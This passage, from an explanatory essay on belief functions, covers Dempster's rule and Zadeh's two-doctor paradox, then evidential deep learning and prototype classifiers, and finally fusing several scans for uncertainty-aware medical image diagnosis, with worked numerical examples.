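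Pignistic probabilities share this weakness. If pneumonia is split into two diagnoses, the 0.3 from the earlier X-ray is divided equally among three diagnoses, two of them pneumonias, and the 0.2 among four. The pignistic probability of pneumonia rises from 0.72 to 0.80, while its belief interval remains 0.5 to 1. A developer who reports only the pignistic probability therefore brings back some of the arbitrariness that using masses avoided.

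A single probability can't distinguish the two cases, but probability theory can. A Bayesian can put a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities, narrow for the well-studied appearance and wide for the blank screen. An ensemble does something similar when its members disagree. Belief functions therefore need a justification beyond the claim that probability can't represent ignorance.

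### Combining two sources of evidence

Dempster's rule combines two mass functions on the same frame. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns each product to the diagnoses that the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have nothing in common, and their products add up to the conflict, κ. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest so that it sums to one again:

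$$m_{\text{both}}(A)=\frac{\sum_{F\cap G=A} m_1(F)\,m_2(G)}{1-\kappa}$$

for every non-empty set A, where F is a set from the first source and G a set from the second. Suppose the patient also has a blood test that gives 0.6 to heart failure and leaves 0.4 on the whole frame. Combining it with the X-ray produces six products.

| X-ray | Blood test: heart failure (0.6) | Blood test: whole frame (0.4) |
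|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (0.5) | Conflict, 0.30 | Pneumonia, 0.20 |
| Pneumonia or heart failure (0.3) | Heart failure, 0.18 | Pneumonia or heart failure, 0.12 |
| Whole frame (0.2) | Heart failure, 0.12 | Whole frame, 0.08 |

The conflict is 0.30, so the rule divides the other products by 0.70. Heart failure ends with a mass of 0.43 and pneumonia with 0.29, while 0.17 stays on the pair and 0.11 on the whole frame. The interval for heart failure moves from [0, 0.5] to [0.43, 0.71]. Ignorance falls from 0.2 to 0.11 because there is more evidence. Adding a source with all its mass on the whole frame would not change these results.

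The rule is valid only if the two sources are independent, or in Shafer's words, "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". According to Dempster's 1967 paper, opinions of people with overlapping experience are not independent, but measurements by different observers on different equipment often are.

Breaking this condition can overstate the evidence. If the original X-ray masses are entered twice, Dempster's rule raises the belief in pneumonia from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the ignorance mass from 0.2 to 0.04. Five copies give a belief of 0.97 and an ignorance mass of 0.0003, all from one X-ray. Averaging the five copies would leave the masses unchanged. The members of a deep ensemble are not exact copies, but they learn from the same images, so combining their outputs with Dempster's rule is also likely to overstate the evidence.

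The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory has methods for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer replied that a Bayesian also has to judge whether those methods fit the evidence before using them. That answer is reasonable for one-off evidence such as testimony, but weaker for image classifiers, because a developer with enough labelled cases can check whether two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Dempster and Shafer wrote in 2007 that people were still asking, as they had in the 1980s, how to recognise independent evidence and what to do when evidence is dependent.

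### What a belief interval does not promise

Dempster showed that the masses define a set of compatible probability distributions, with belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest values in the set. For pneumonia, these values are 0.5 and 1. But Dempster's rule does not treat the interval between them only as bounds on the true probability, as becomes clear when a new test rules out a diagnosis.

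Suppose a test excludes pneumonia with certainty. The 0.5 on pneumonia becomes conflict, the 0.3 on "pneumonia or heart failure" moves to heart failure, and the 0.2 on the whole frame moves to "heart failure or normal". Rescaling the last two masses to sum to 1 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the interval for heart failure is 0.6 to 1.

Reading the original intervals as bounds gives a different answer. The whole 0.3 might have belonged to pneumonia and the whole 0.2 to normal, so that heart failure had zero probability from the start. Alternatively, normal might have had zero probability, which would make heart failure certain once pneumonia is excluded. The probability of heart failure after that exclusion could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. Dempster proved that this approach never gives a narrower interval than Dempster's rule does.

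In Shafer's view, interpreting belief functions as bounds on probabilities belongs to a different theory, which the statistician Peter Walley developed under the name of imprecise probabilities. With the coded message, the narrower interval makes sense because excluding pneumonia shows that the message did not mean "pneumonia", and the other two meanings keep their odds of 3 to 2. That reasoning does not guarantee that between 50% and 100% of patients with such an X-ray have pneumonia, which researchers have to test against real outcomes.

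### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), in which two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis, the other assigns 0.99 to concussion, and both assign the remaining 0.01 to a brain tumour.

The tumour is the only diagnosis the doctors have in common, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, or complete certainty that the patient has a tumour. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calls this a "dictatorial result", in which a tiny agreement becomes complete certainty. The answer would still be 1 if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million. *DSmT*, a paper advocating a rival theory, also criticises this insensitivity to the size of the agreement.

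The result is less strange if we take the doctors literally. The first gives concussion exactly zero and the second gives meningitis exactly zero, so if neither can be wrong, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) likewise attributes the counterintuitive answer to using the rule on experts who are not fully reliable. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities for the three diagnoses and treated the two opinions as independent would multiply the same numbers and reach the same certainty, so the problem is not specific to belief functions.

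Shafer's 1976 book already contained a remedy, called discounting. Before combining the sources, the analyst moves a fraction α of each one's mass to the whole frame, to allow for the chance that the source is unreliable:

$$m'(A)=(1-\alpha)\,m(A)\ \text{ for } A\neq\Omega, \qquad m'(\Omega)=(1-\alpha)\,m(\Omega)+\alpha$$

where Ω is the whole frame. With α = 0.1, the first doctor's masses become 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on the whole frame. The second doctor's change in the same way. The conflict falls to 0.81, and the certainty disappears.

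| Mass moved to ignorance | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.057 | 0.471 | 0.471 | under 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.053 |

With a 10% discount, belief in a tumour is about 1% and its plausibility about 6%. Meningitis and concussion are equally likely, as most people would conclude when two equally trustworthy doctors disagree. Even a 0.1% discount lowers belief in the tumour to about 6%, so Zadeh's result depends on treating both doctors as almost infallible.

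*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that the two doctors can be equally reliable and that discounting beforehand can't solve every problem with the rule. Equal reliability doesn't prevent discounting here, since the table applies the same discount to both doctors. Choosing the discount is a more serious difficulty, because an analyst who chooses it only after seeing an absurd answer is correcting the answer by hand. In image diagnosis, a developer can at least estimate a source's reliability from its errors on held-out images.

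Others would change the rule. One option is to leave the conflict on the empty set instead of discarding it, so that the 0.9999 remains visible as a warning. Another is the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one source is right and assigns each product to the union of the two sets. It puts 98% of the mass on "meningitis or concussion" and gives a tumour a plausibility of 2%. *Zadeh Example*, in the documentation of the R package dst, gets the same answer with Dempster's rule by remodelling the case as a small network of beliefs. Under the disjunctive rule, however, agreement between sources never strengthens a belief. Two doctors who each put 0.8 on pneumonia and 0.2 on the whole frame end with only 0.64 on pneumonia, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.96.

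Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit modelled on Zadeh's example and report that its output contradicts Dempster's rule. The experiment shows that one physical way of merging two signals does not follow the rule, but it can hardly establish how to weigh the opinions of two fallible doctors.

### Does a decision need a single probability?

A doctor eventually has to decide whether to treat the patient. Many Bayesians argue that consistent choices require a single probability for each diagnosis, and that keeping belief and plausibility apart only postpones choosing that probability. In 1986 the statistician John Pratt told Shafer that it was "a waste of time" to look for some other kind of rationality.

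The usual argument for making beliefs sum to one, as probabilities do, involves bets. Suppose someone treats the beliefs from the chest X-ray as fair prices and sells three tickets, each of which pays £1 if its diagnosis is correct. The pneumonia ticket costs 50p and the other two are free. The seller collects 50p but must pay out £1 whichever diagnosis is correct. Prices that sum to one avoid this sure loss.

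The argument works only if belief must be both the buying and the selling price. A cautious person could buy the pneumonia ticket for at most its belief value of 50p and sell it for at least its plausibility of £1. That person would decline many bets but couldn't be forced into a sure loss. But a doctor can't always decline, because withholding treatment is also a choice.

Smets accepted that people need probabilities to make decisions, but not to hold beliefs. In the transferable belief model, developed with Robert Kennes, people hold and combine their beliefs as masses and convert them to pignistic probabilities only when they have to act. Pignistic probabilities sum to one, which protects the ticket seller from a guaranteed loss. The order of the steps affects the result: heart failure gets a pignistic probability of 0.80 if the test excludes pneumonia before the conversion, but 0.76 if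 the conversion comes first and ordinary probability theory then removes pneumonia. Bayesians can fairly object that bets placed before and after the test will not always be consistent with each other. Other decision methods skip the conversion and compare the worst and best expected results of each action.

Converting to a single probability also discards the distinction the masses were meant to preserve. The well-studied appearance and the blank screen both give pneumonia a pignistic probability of 1/3, so a doctor who can only treat or not treat would act the same way in both cases. Knowing how much of the uncertainty is ignorance helps when the doctor has another option, such as repeating the X-ray or asking a specialist. A new image is clearly worth taking when the screen is blank, but it may add little when the appearance is well understood. A Bayesian can reach the same conclusion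 by calculating how much a new image is likely to change the probabilities, but this requires a model of what is unknown as well as the 1/3.

Adding a complete set of probabilities also removes the ignorance. Dempster proved that if one source is an ordinary probability distribution, the combined result is too, however much ignorance the other source contains. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, 10% have heart failure and 70% are normal, and the X-ray masses do not already reflect how common each condition is. Dempster's rule multiplies each percentage by the plausibility of that diagnosis and rescales, which gives 0.51, 0.13 and 0.36 with no ignorance mass. If the plausibilities are proportional to how often each condition produces such an X-ray, this is exactly Bayes' rule. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a doctor always has a trustworthy starting probability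 for every diagnosis, which Bayesians assume and belief functions do not require.

Shafer never claimed that rationality requires belief functions, and largely left others to work out how to make decisions with them. Shafer views both the Bayesian and belief-function approaches as ways of assessing evidence, either of which may fail on a particular problem.

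## How does a neural network learn to output belief masses?

In the examples so far, a person chose the masses. A neural network has to learn them from labelled images, but a label gives only the correct diagnosis, not how much evidence the image contains, so the developer has no correct ignorance mass to train the network on. Two main methods avoid this problem. Evidential deep learning (EDL) treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence and computes the ignorance mass from their total. Prototype-based classifiers compare each image with learned examples and assign a higher ignorance mass the further the image is from them.

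### From evidence to a belief interval

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced EDL in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. Their network is an ordinary image classifier except at the last step, where a function that never goes below zero replaces softmax. For K diagnoses, the network outputs K amounts of evidence, $e_1, \dots, e_K$. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and the sum of the parameters is its strength, S:

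$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k = K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

The belief in each diagnosis and the ignorance mass are then

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

These K + 1 masses sum to 1. With no evidence, S equals K and the ignorance mass is 1. Adding evidence for any diagnosis lowers the ignorance mass.

The formulas come from subjective logic, a version of belief-function theory that pairs each set of masses of this kind with one Dirichlet distribution. That distribution gives every possible list of class probabilities p a density:

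$$D(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Imagine a doctor who starts with no view about how common three diagnoses are among patients with a certain X-ray appearance, and then sees 17 such patients, all with pneumonia. A Bayesian would describe the doctor's new state of knowledge by a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 18, 1 and 1. Evidence therefore plays the role of a count of similar past cases. But the network does not count any cases. Its evidence is simply whatever output made the training loss small.

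The mean of the Dirichlet distribution provides an ordinary probability for each diagnosis:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S} = b_k + \frac{u}{K}$$

If the diagnoses are pneumonia, heart failure and normal, the pignistic probability of each is its belief plus a third of the ignorance. Two images can have the same probability for a diagnosis but very different masses.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
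| Evidence | 17, 0, 0 | 179, 9, 9 |
| Strength S | 20 | 200 |
| Belief in pneumonia | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Ignorance mass | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Belief interval for pneumonia | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.895 to 0.91 |

Image A has little evidence, but all of it supports pneumonia. Image B has over ten times as much evidence, a small part of which supports the other two diagnoses. A softmax classifier could output 0.90 for pneumonia on both images.

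EDL also differs from softmax in that adding the same constant to every score changes its output. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 4 and 1 as for logits of 104 and 101. If the same numbers were amounts of evidence for two diagnoses, 4 and 1 would give the first diagnosis a probability of 0.71, with an ignorance mass of 0.29, while 104 and 101 would give it a probability of 0.51, with an ignorance mass of 0.01. In EDL, a large amount of nearly balanced evidence means the case is well understood but ambiguous.

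The belief interval does not necessarily contain most of the Dirichlet distribution's probability. For image A, the distribution gives a 20% chance that the true probability of pneumonia is below 0.85, the bottom of the interval. For image B, it gives about a 28% chance that the true probability is inside the interval, between 0.895 and 0.91. The interval contains less of the distribution as evidence increases because its width is inversely proportional to S, whereas the Dirichlet's standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of S. From image A to image B, the interval becomes ten times narrower, but the standard deviation falls only from 0.065 to 0.021.

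The ignorance mass also depends on the number of possible diagnoses. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues with ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one class leave an ignorance mass of 0.2. With two classes, the same evidence would leave 0.05. Splitting heart failure into two types would raise image A's ignorance mass from 0.15 to 0.19 if the evidence stayed the same. Ignorance masses from EDL models with different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable. A general belief function does not tie the ignorance mass to the number of classes in this way.

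### Training on the expected squared error

For each training image, let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. If the network output a single list of probabilities, its squared error would be the sum of $(y_k - p_k)^2$. EDL outputs a distribution over such lists, so Sensoy and colleagues use the average squared error over that distribution:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} E\left[(y_k - p_k)^2\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(y_k^2 - 2y_k E[p_k] + E[p_k^2]\right)$$

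The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Replacing $E[p_k^2]$ accordingly and inserting the known variance of a Dirichlet distribution gives

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

The first sum is the Brier score of the mean probabilities, in the version that adds the squared differences across the diagnoses. The second is the total variance, which shrinks as evidence grows.

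| Evidence | Loss if pneumonia is correct | Loss if heart failure is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Image A (17, 0, 0) | 0.024 | 1.724 |
| Image B (179, 9, 9) | 0.016 | 1.716 |

If the network can't determine which diagnosis is correct, outputting no evidence gives a much lower loss (0.833) than committing to the wrong answer (1.724). This way, training can teach a network to express ignorance without any target for it. But image B has a slightly lower loss than image A in both columns, even when pneumonia is wrong, because more evidence at the same probabilities always reduces the variance and therefore the loss.

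Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on the logarithm of the probability. They found that these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results, but left the theoretical explanation to later work.

### The penalty on evidence for wrong diagnoses

A network may learn a pattern that usually supports one class but sometimes appears in another. In handwritten digits, for example, a large circle suggests a zero, but some sixes also contain one. If the training set has few such sixes, the network may continue to output evidence for zero on them, because reducing that evidence would raise the loss on the many real zeros. Sensoy and colleagues added a penalty to the loss because they wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero on images that the network cannot classify correctly.

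The penalty first sets the parameter of the correct diagnosis to 1, as if it had no evidence, and keeps the others:

$$\tilde\alpha_k = y_k + (1-y_k)\,\alpha_k$$

It then measures how far the Dirichlet distribution with these parameters is from the uniform one, whose parameters are all 1. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. The full loss for an image is

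$$L + \lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big[D(p\mid\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,D(p\mid 1,\dots,1)\big]$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the weight of the penalty. If pneumonia is correct, the penalty at full weight is 0 for image A and 2.20 for image B, because image B has 9 units of evidence for each wrong diagnosis. If heart failure is correct, the penalties are 3.30 and 6.30. These figures are far larger than the differences in squared error between the two images, so the penalty strongly discourages outputs like image B's. It never applies to evidence for the correct diagnosis, so that evidence can grow without limit.

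The penalty makes the network assign a high ignorance mass to images that are ambiguous but well represented in the training data, even though separate masses were supposed to distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Suppose there are only two possible diseases, and an appearance is equally common in both, with thousands of examples in the training set. The ideal masses are 0.5 on each disease and no ignorance. Without the penalty, the average loss keeps falling as evidence for both diseases grows, so the masses approach this ideal. With the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs only about 0.12 units of evidence for each disease, which gives an ignorance mass of about 0.89. More training images would not change that result.

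Sensoy and colleagues increase the penalty's weight gradually, using $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$, where t is the epoch number and an epoch is one pass through the training images. Early in training, the network misclassifies many images that it will later get right. A full penalty at that stage could push it towards giving no evidence for any class before it has learned useful features.

The length of training therefore affects how much the penalty matters. Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi (2026), in *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, trained EDL networks for 20 epochs and kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out images. In the one run for which they list the epoch, that version came from epoch 2, when the penalty's weight was at most 0.2. The penalty has little influence on a network saved this early, which may help explain why their networks trained with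 and without it gave similar results on clean images.

The original tests of EDL used digits and everyday photographs. When Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten 1, a softmax network classified it as a 2 and then as a 5 with high probability, while the EDL network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also trained networks on five categories of photographs and tested them on five others. EDL spread its probability more evenly over the unfamiliar photographs than Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble did. Its accuracy on the familiar categories was 83%, compared with 84% for dropout, 79% for the ensemble and 76% for plain softmax. However, a network that was uncertain about every image would also do well on the unfamiliar photographs. A more convincing result is that EDL's accuracy on familiar images rose as the researchers discarded those with the highest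 ignorance mass.

### What these masses cannot express

EDL, like some other networks, gives mass only to single diagnoses and the whole frame, so its belief intervals are all as wide as the ignorance mass. For image A, where the ignorance mass is 0.15, the interval for pneumonia runs from 0.85 to 1.00, and the intervals for heart failure and normal both run from 0 to 0.15.

EDL cannot exactly represent the chest X-ray's masses of 0.5 on pneumonia, 0.3 on "pneumonia or heart failure" and 0.2 on the whole frame. Moving the 0.3 to the whole frame would raise the plausibility of a normal X-ray from 0.2 to 0.5, even though that evidence counts against a normal X-ray. Splitting it equally between the two diseases would raise the belief in heart failure from 0 to 0.15, although nothing in the X-ray supports heart failure over pneumonia. This limitation matters because radiologists can often rule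 out some diagnoses without being able to choose between the rest.

Some methods do assign mass to sets of classes. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) cites a 2023 extension, hyper evidential deep learning, for uncertainty about composite classes. Another option is to compute the masses from an existing network. Denoeux (2023), in *Introduction to the evclass package*, points out that ordinary softmax networks are also evidential classifiers, and Denoeux's software can calculate a mass for every set of classes from a trained network. The manual warns that large numbers of classes may cause memory problems. Such a network is not trained to represent ignorance, so its masses need testing as much as those from EDL.

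### A ceiling on confidence

In EDL, the ignorance mass limits the largest probability the network can output. Confidence is highest when all the belief, 1 − u, goes to one diagnosis. That diagnosis also receives its equal share of the ignorance, u/K, so the confidence c satisfies

$$c \le 1-u+\frac{u}{K} = 1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,u$$

For image A, the ceiling on confidence is 1 − (2/3) × 0.15 = 0.90, which equals its confidence. For image B, the ceiling is 0.99, but its confidence is lower because some of the evidence supports other diagnoses.

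A network needs more evidence to reach high confidence when there are more possible diagnoses. To output a confidence of 0.99, it needs at least 98 units of evidence with two diagnoses, 197 with three and 1,286 with 14.

The same reasoning gives a minimum Brier score. Even if all the belief is on the correct diagnosis, its probability is (K − 1)u/K below 1, and each of the other K − 1 diagnoses has a probability of u/K. The Brier score is therefore at least

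$$\left(\frac{(K-1)u}{K}\right)^2 + (K-1)\left(\frac{u}{K}\right)^2 = \frac{K-1}{K}\,u^2$$

Hasan and colleagues derived both limits. In their four-class example, an ignorance mass of 0.2 limits confidence to 0.85 and makes the Brier score at least 0.03, even when the diagnosis is correct.

Hasan and colleagues measured something close to this. They trained networks to sort blood-smear images into one benign class and three types of leukaemia, then tested them on 3,242 images from another collection. EDL was right on 99.86% and softmax on 99.92%, but EDL had a calibration error of 0.149 and softmax 0.003. Their Brier scores were 0.034 and 0.0016. Since EDL made almost no mistakes, its calibration error must come almost entirely from underconfidence, with an average confidence of about 0.85. Hasan and colleagues warn against treating the algebraic limit as the cause, and belief spread over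 several classes would also lower the confidence, but an ignorance mass that remains around 0.2 on easy images is enough to produce underconfidence of this size.

### Learning from prototypes

The EDL formulas do not ensure that the evidence falls when an image is unfamiliar. The evidence comes from the same kind of network as a softmax classifier's logits and, like them, can grow as the input moves away from the training data. Prototype-based classifiers are designed to lower the evidence as the input gets farther from the prototypes.

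Thierry Denoeux proposed the design in 2000, and Tong and colleagues attached it to modern image networks. The network first turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which place it at a point in a feature space. The last layer stores a number of learned points in the same space, the prototypes. Each prototype i supports the image according to the distance $d_i$ between them:

$$s_i = a_i \exp\!\left(-(\eta_i d_i)^2\right)$$

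Here $a_i$ is the prototype's maximum support, between 0 and 1, and $\eta_i$ determines how quickly the support falls with distance. The prototype then assigns the mass $s_i$ to one or more diagnoses and leaves the remaining $1-s_i$ on the whole frame. If $h_{ij}$ is the degree to which prototype i belongs to diagnosis j,

$$m_i(\{j\}) = h_{ij}\,s_i, \qquad m_i(\Omega) = 1-s_i$$

Dempster's rule combines the masses from all the prototypes. Training on labelled images jointly adjusts the features, the positions of the prototypes and their links to diagnoses.

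Suppose there is one prototype for pneumonia and one for heart failure, a distance of 1 apart. Both have a maximum support of 0.9, and η is 1. The example omits a prototype for normal X-rays to keep the arithmetic short.

| Position of the image | Distance to pneumonia prototype | Distance to heart failure prototype | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pneumonia | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
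| Halfway between | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outside the familiar region | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.09 | under 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Far away | 3.0 | 4.0 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

The ambiguous image halfway between the prototypes gets balanced beliefs with little ignorance, while the distant images get almost pure ignorance. Unlike the EDL penalty, this design can therefore distinguish a familiar but ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one. In Hein and colleagues' radial basis function network, the same mechanism makes the probabilities nearly equal far from every stored example, but here it produces an ignorance mass.

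The guarantee applies only to distances in feature space. The network learns features that separate the listed diagnoses, and these features may place a tuberculosis X-ray right next to a pneumonia prototype. The classifier would then output high belief in pneumonia and little ignorance. Tong and colleagues' results with everyday photographs fit this concern. After training on ten categories, their classifiers rejected more handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training images, than photographs of unfamiliar objects.

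Dempster's rule also requires independent evidence, and prototypes learned from the same images are not independent. If ten pneumonia prototypes each give a support of 0.3, the combined ignorance mass is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, compared with 0.70 for one prototype alone. Training can partly correct for this by lowering each prototype's support, since it adjusts the supports with the rule already in place, but the ignorance mass still can't be interpreted independently of the training.

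The two approaches have confusingly similar names. Tong and colleagues call theirs an "evidential deep-learning classifier", although it is not EDL in the sense used here. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning*, caution against confusing the two. They regard EDL as a Bayesian method because it learns a distribution over class probabilities, even though its parameters can be rewritten as masses. The distinction is little guide to which works better, but it affects what a developer may do with the output, because Dempster's rule has a clear justification for combining evidence from separate sources and a weaker one for combining summaries of Dirichlet distributions.

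### Answering with a set of diagnoses

Tong and colleagues' classifier gives no mass to pairs of diagnoses, but it can still output "pneumonia or heart failure". The set comes from a separate decision step that assigns a value to each possible answer. A correct single diagnosis is worth 1 and an incorrect answer is worth 0. A set that contains the right diagnosis is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the user tolerates vague answers. At one setting, a correct pair is worth 0.8 and the full set of three diagnoses is worth 0.68.

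The mass on the whole frame could belong to any diagnosis, so the expected value of an answer is uncertain. A pessimist counts that mass at the lowest value it could have, and an optimist counts it at the highest. Taking a weighted average of the two lets us choose how cautious to be. With equal weights, the expected values for the images in the table above are as follows.

| Position of the image | "Pneumonia" | "Pneumonia or heart failure" | All three diagnoses |
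|---|---|---|---|
| Near pneumonia | **0.90** | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Halfway between | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.68 |
| Outside the familiar region | 0.55 | 0.44 | **0.68** |

The classifier gives the answer with the highest value, shown in bold. It names one disease for the familiar image, two for the ambiguous one and none in particular for the unfamiliar one. A doctor could use each answer differently. But the answers depend on the chosen values as well as the masses. A full pessimist would choose all three diagnoses for the ambiguous image, because the pair would then be worth only 0.66.

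On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, replacing softmax with the prototype layer barely changed accuracy when the classifier had to name a single category. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 89.8% with one image network and from 93.5% to 93.6% with another, and fell from 99.2% to 99.1% with a third. When Tong and colleagues let the classifier answer with a set of categories, the sets often made sense, such as "cat or dog" and "deer or horse". When a correct pair scored 0.8, the classifier gave a set for 14% of the test images.

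Softmax networks using the same values rarely chose sets unless the user tolerated vague answers almost completely. Overconfidence may explain part of this difference, because extreme probabilities make a single answer look better than it is. A temperature-scaled softmax might therefore have chosen sets more often. When a correct pair was worth only 0.7, however, the evidential classifiers scored below softmax because they gave sets for images they would otherwise have classified correctly.

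### Fusing several scans

Doctors often have several kinds of scan of the same patient. Belief masses seem well suited to combining them, because a scan with little relevant information can have most of its mass on the whole frame, which limits its effect on the result. Dempster's rule provides this advantage only when the inputs put some mass on the whole frame. *An innovative framework based on GMV-ALFF multi-modal MRI and Gaussian data augmentation* applies the rule to plain probabilities from two networks that classify psychiatric disorders. These probabilities put no mass on the whole frame, so the rule multiplies and rescales them. If both networks give a disorder a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 0.94, still with no ignorance mass.

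Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving multi-modal brain disease diagnosis performance using only single-modal images*, fuse evidential masses with Dempster's rule. When a patient has only one scan, the system generates the features of the missing scans from it, then combines the masses from the real and generated features. This can improve the diagnosis because the generator has learned how the scans relate in other patients. But all the masses for that patient come from one scan, so they are not independent, and Dempster's rule is likely to overstate the evidence.

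Even real scans are not equally informative, and a scan may show one kind of tissue well and another badly. Ordinary discounting moves the same share of a source's mass to the whole frame whatever the diagnosis. Contextual discounting instead gives the source a separate reliability $\beta_k$ for each possible truth k, and adjusts the plausibility of each diagnosis accordingly:

$$\text{Pl}'(k) = 1-\beta_k+\beta_k\,\text{Pl}(k)$$

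Huang and colleagues illustrate contextual discounting with a cardiologist who assigns a mass of 0.7 to a heart disease, 0.2 to a lung disease and 0.1 to the whole frame, which represents ignorance. The cardiologist is fully reliable when the patient has the heart disease but only 60% reliable when the patient has the lung disease. Discounting leaves the plausibility of the heart disease at 0.8 and raises that of the lung disease from 0.3 to 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.58. Belief in the heart disease falls from 0.70 to 0.42, because a cardiologist who often misses lung disease can't rule it out, and the mass on the whole frame rises from 0.10 to 0.38.

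*Evidence fusion with contextual discounting for multi-modality medical image segmentation* (Huang, Denoeux and colleagues, 2022) first applied this method to deep networks, and the 2023 study extended it. Each type of scan has its own image network and prototype layer. The system learns the reliabilities together with its other parameters. For each class, it multiplies the adjusted plausibilities from the different scans, then rescales the results to sum to one across classes. The final output is a single probability for each class, and the ignorance masses affect only how the scans are combined.

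Both studies test segmentation, in which the network labels every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) instead of diagnosing the patient. The 2023 study used paired PET and CT scans from 173 patients with lymphoma. PET scans show metabolic activity, and CT scans show anatomy. In each of five runs, the researchers trained the network on 138 patients and tested it on 18. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted tumour and the experts' outline, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

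| Method | ECE | Brier score | NLL | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.310 | 0.770 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.400 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.343 | 0.802 |
| Prototype layer, scans stacked as one input | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.191 | 0.805 |
| Prototype layers fused with learned reliabilities | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.180 | 0.811 |

The fused system did best on every score, but most of the improvement in NLL came from the prototype layer. Fusion lowered NLL only from 0.191 to 0.180, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure, and the gain in Dice score over the single prototype layer was not statistically significant. The comparison also lacks a temperature-scaled softmax and a version of the fusion without discounting, so it can't show whether the learned reliabilities helped or whether separate networks for the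 two scans were enough. With a separate network for each of the four types of MRI scan in the 2022 study, the fused system needed about four times the parameters and computation of a single softmax network.

The 2023 study repeated the comparison with three image networks on 1,251 brain tumour cases, each with four types of MRI scan. Fusion improved the average Dice score of all three networks, for example from 0.877 to 0.893 with the most accurate one. Its advantage in probability quality was less consistent. With the weakest network, fusion cut the calibration error from 0.071 to 0.060. With one of the stronger networks, its calibration error was 0.051, the same as Monte Carlo dropout's, and with the other, dropout had the better NLL, 1.756 against 1.787. The researchers did not test ensembles on these scans because they lacked the computing resources.

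Huang and colleagues present the learned reliabilities as a further benefit because they show which scans matter for which tissue. The values are from the 2022 study.

| Type of MRI scan | Enhancing tumour | Swelling around the tumour | Dead or non-enhancing core |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 with contrast agent | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| T1 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| T2 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FLAIR | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

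The values for FLAIR agree with medical knowledge, since this type of scan is especially sensitive to swelling. But the coefficients do not measure how accurate each scan is by itself, and a radiologist who read them that way would trust plain T1 too little and CT too much. For swelling, a network given only plain T1 scans had a Dice score of 0.678 and one given only T1 scans with contrast agent had 0.683, yet their reliabilities are 0.04 and 0.97. The plain scan probably gets a low value because it adds little once the other scans are available. For lymphoma, CT alone had a Dice score of 0.543, far below the 0.781 of PET, but its learned reliability was 0.975. A CT network that already leaves much of its mass on the whole frame may need little further discounting.

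## Does the ignorance mass measure what the model does not know?

An EDL network is trained without correct values for the ignorance mass, so its training loss determines the mass it learns. Since 2022, several theoretical papers have argued that this mass has little to do with the model's lack of knowledge.

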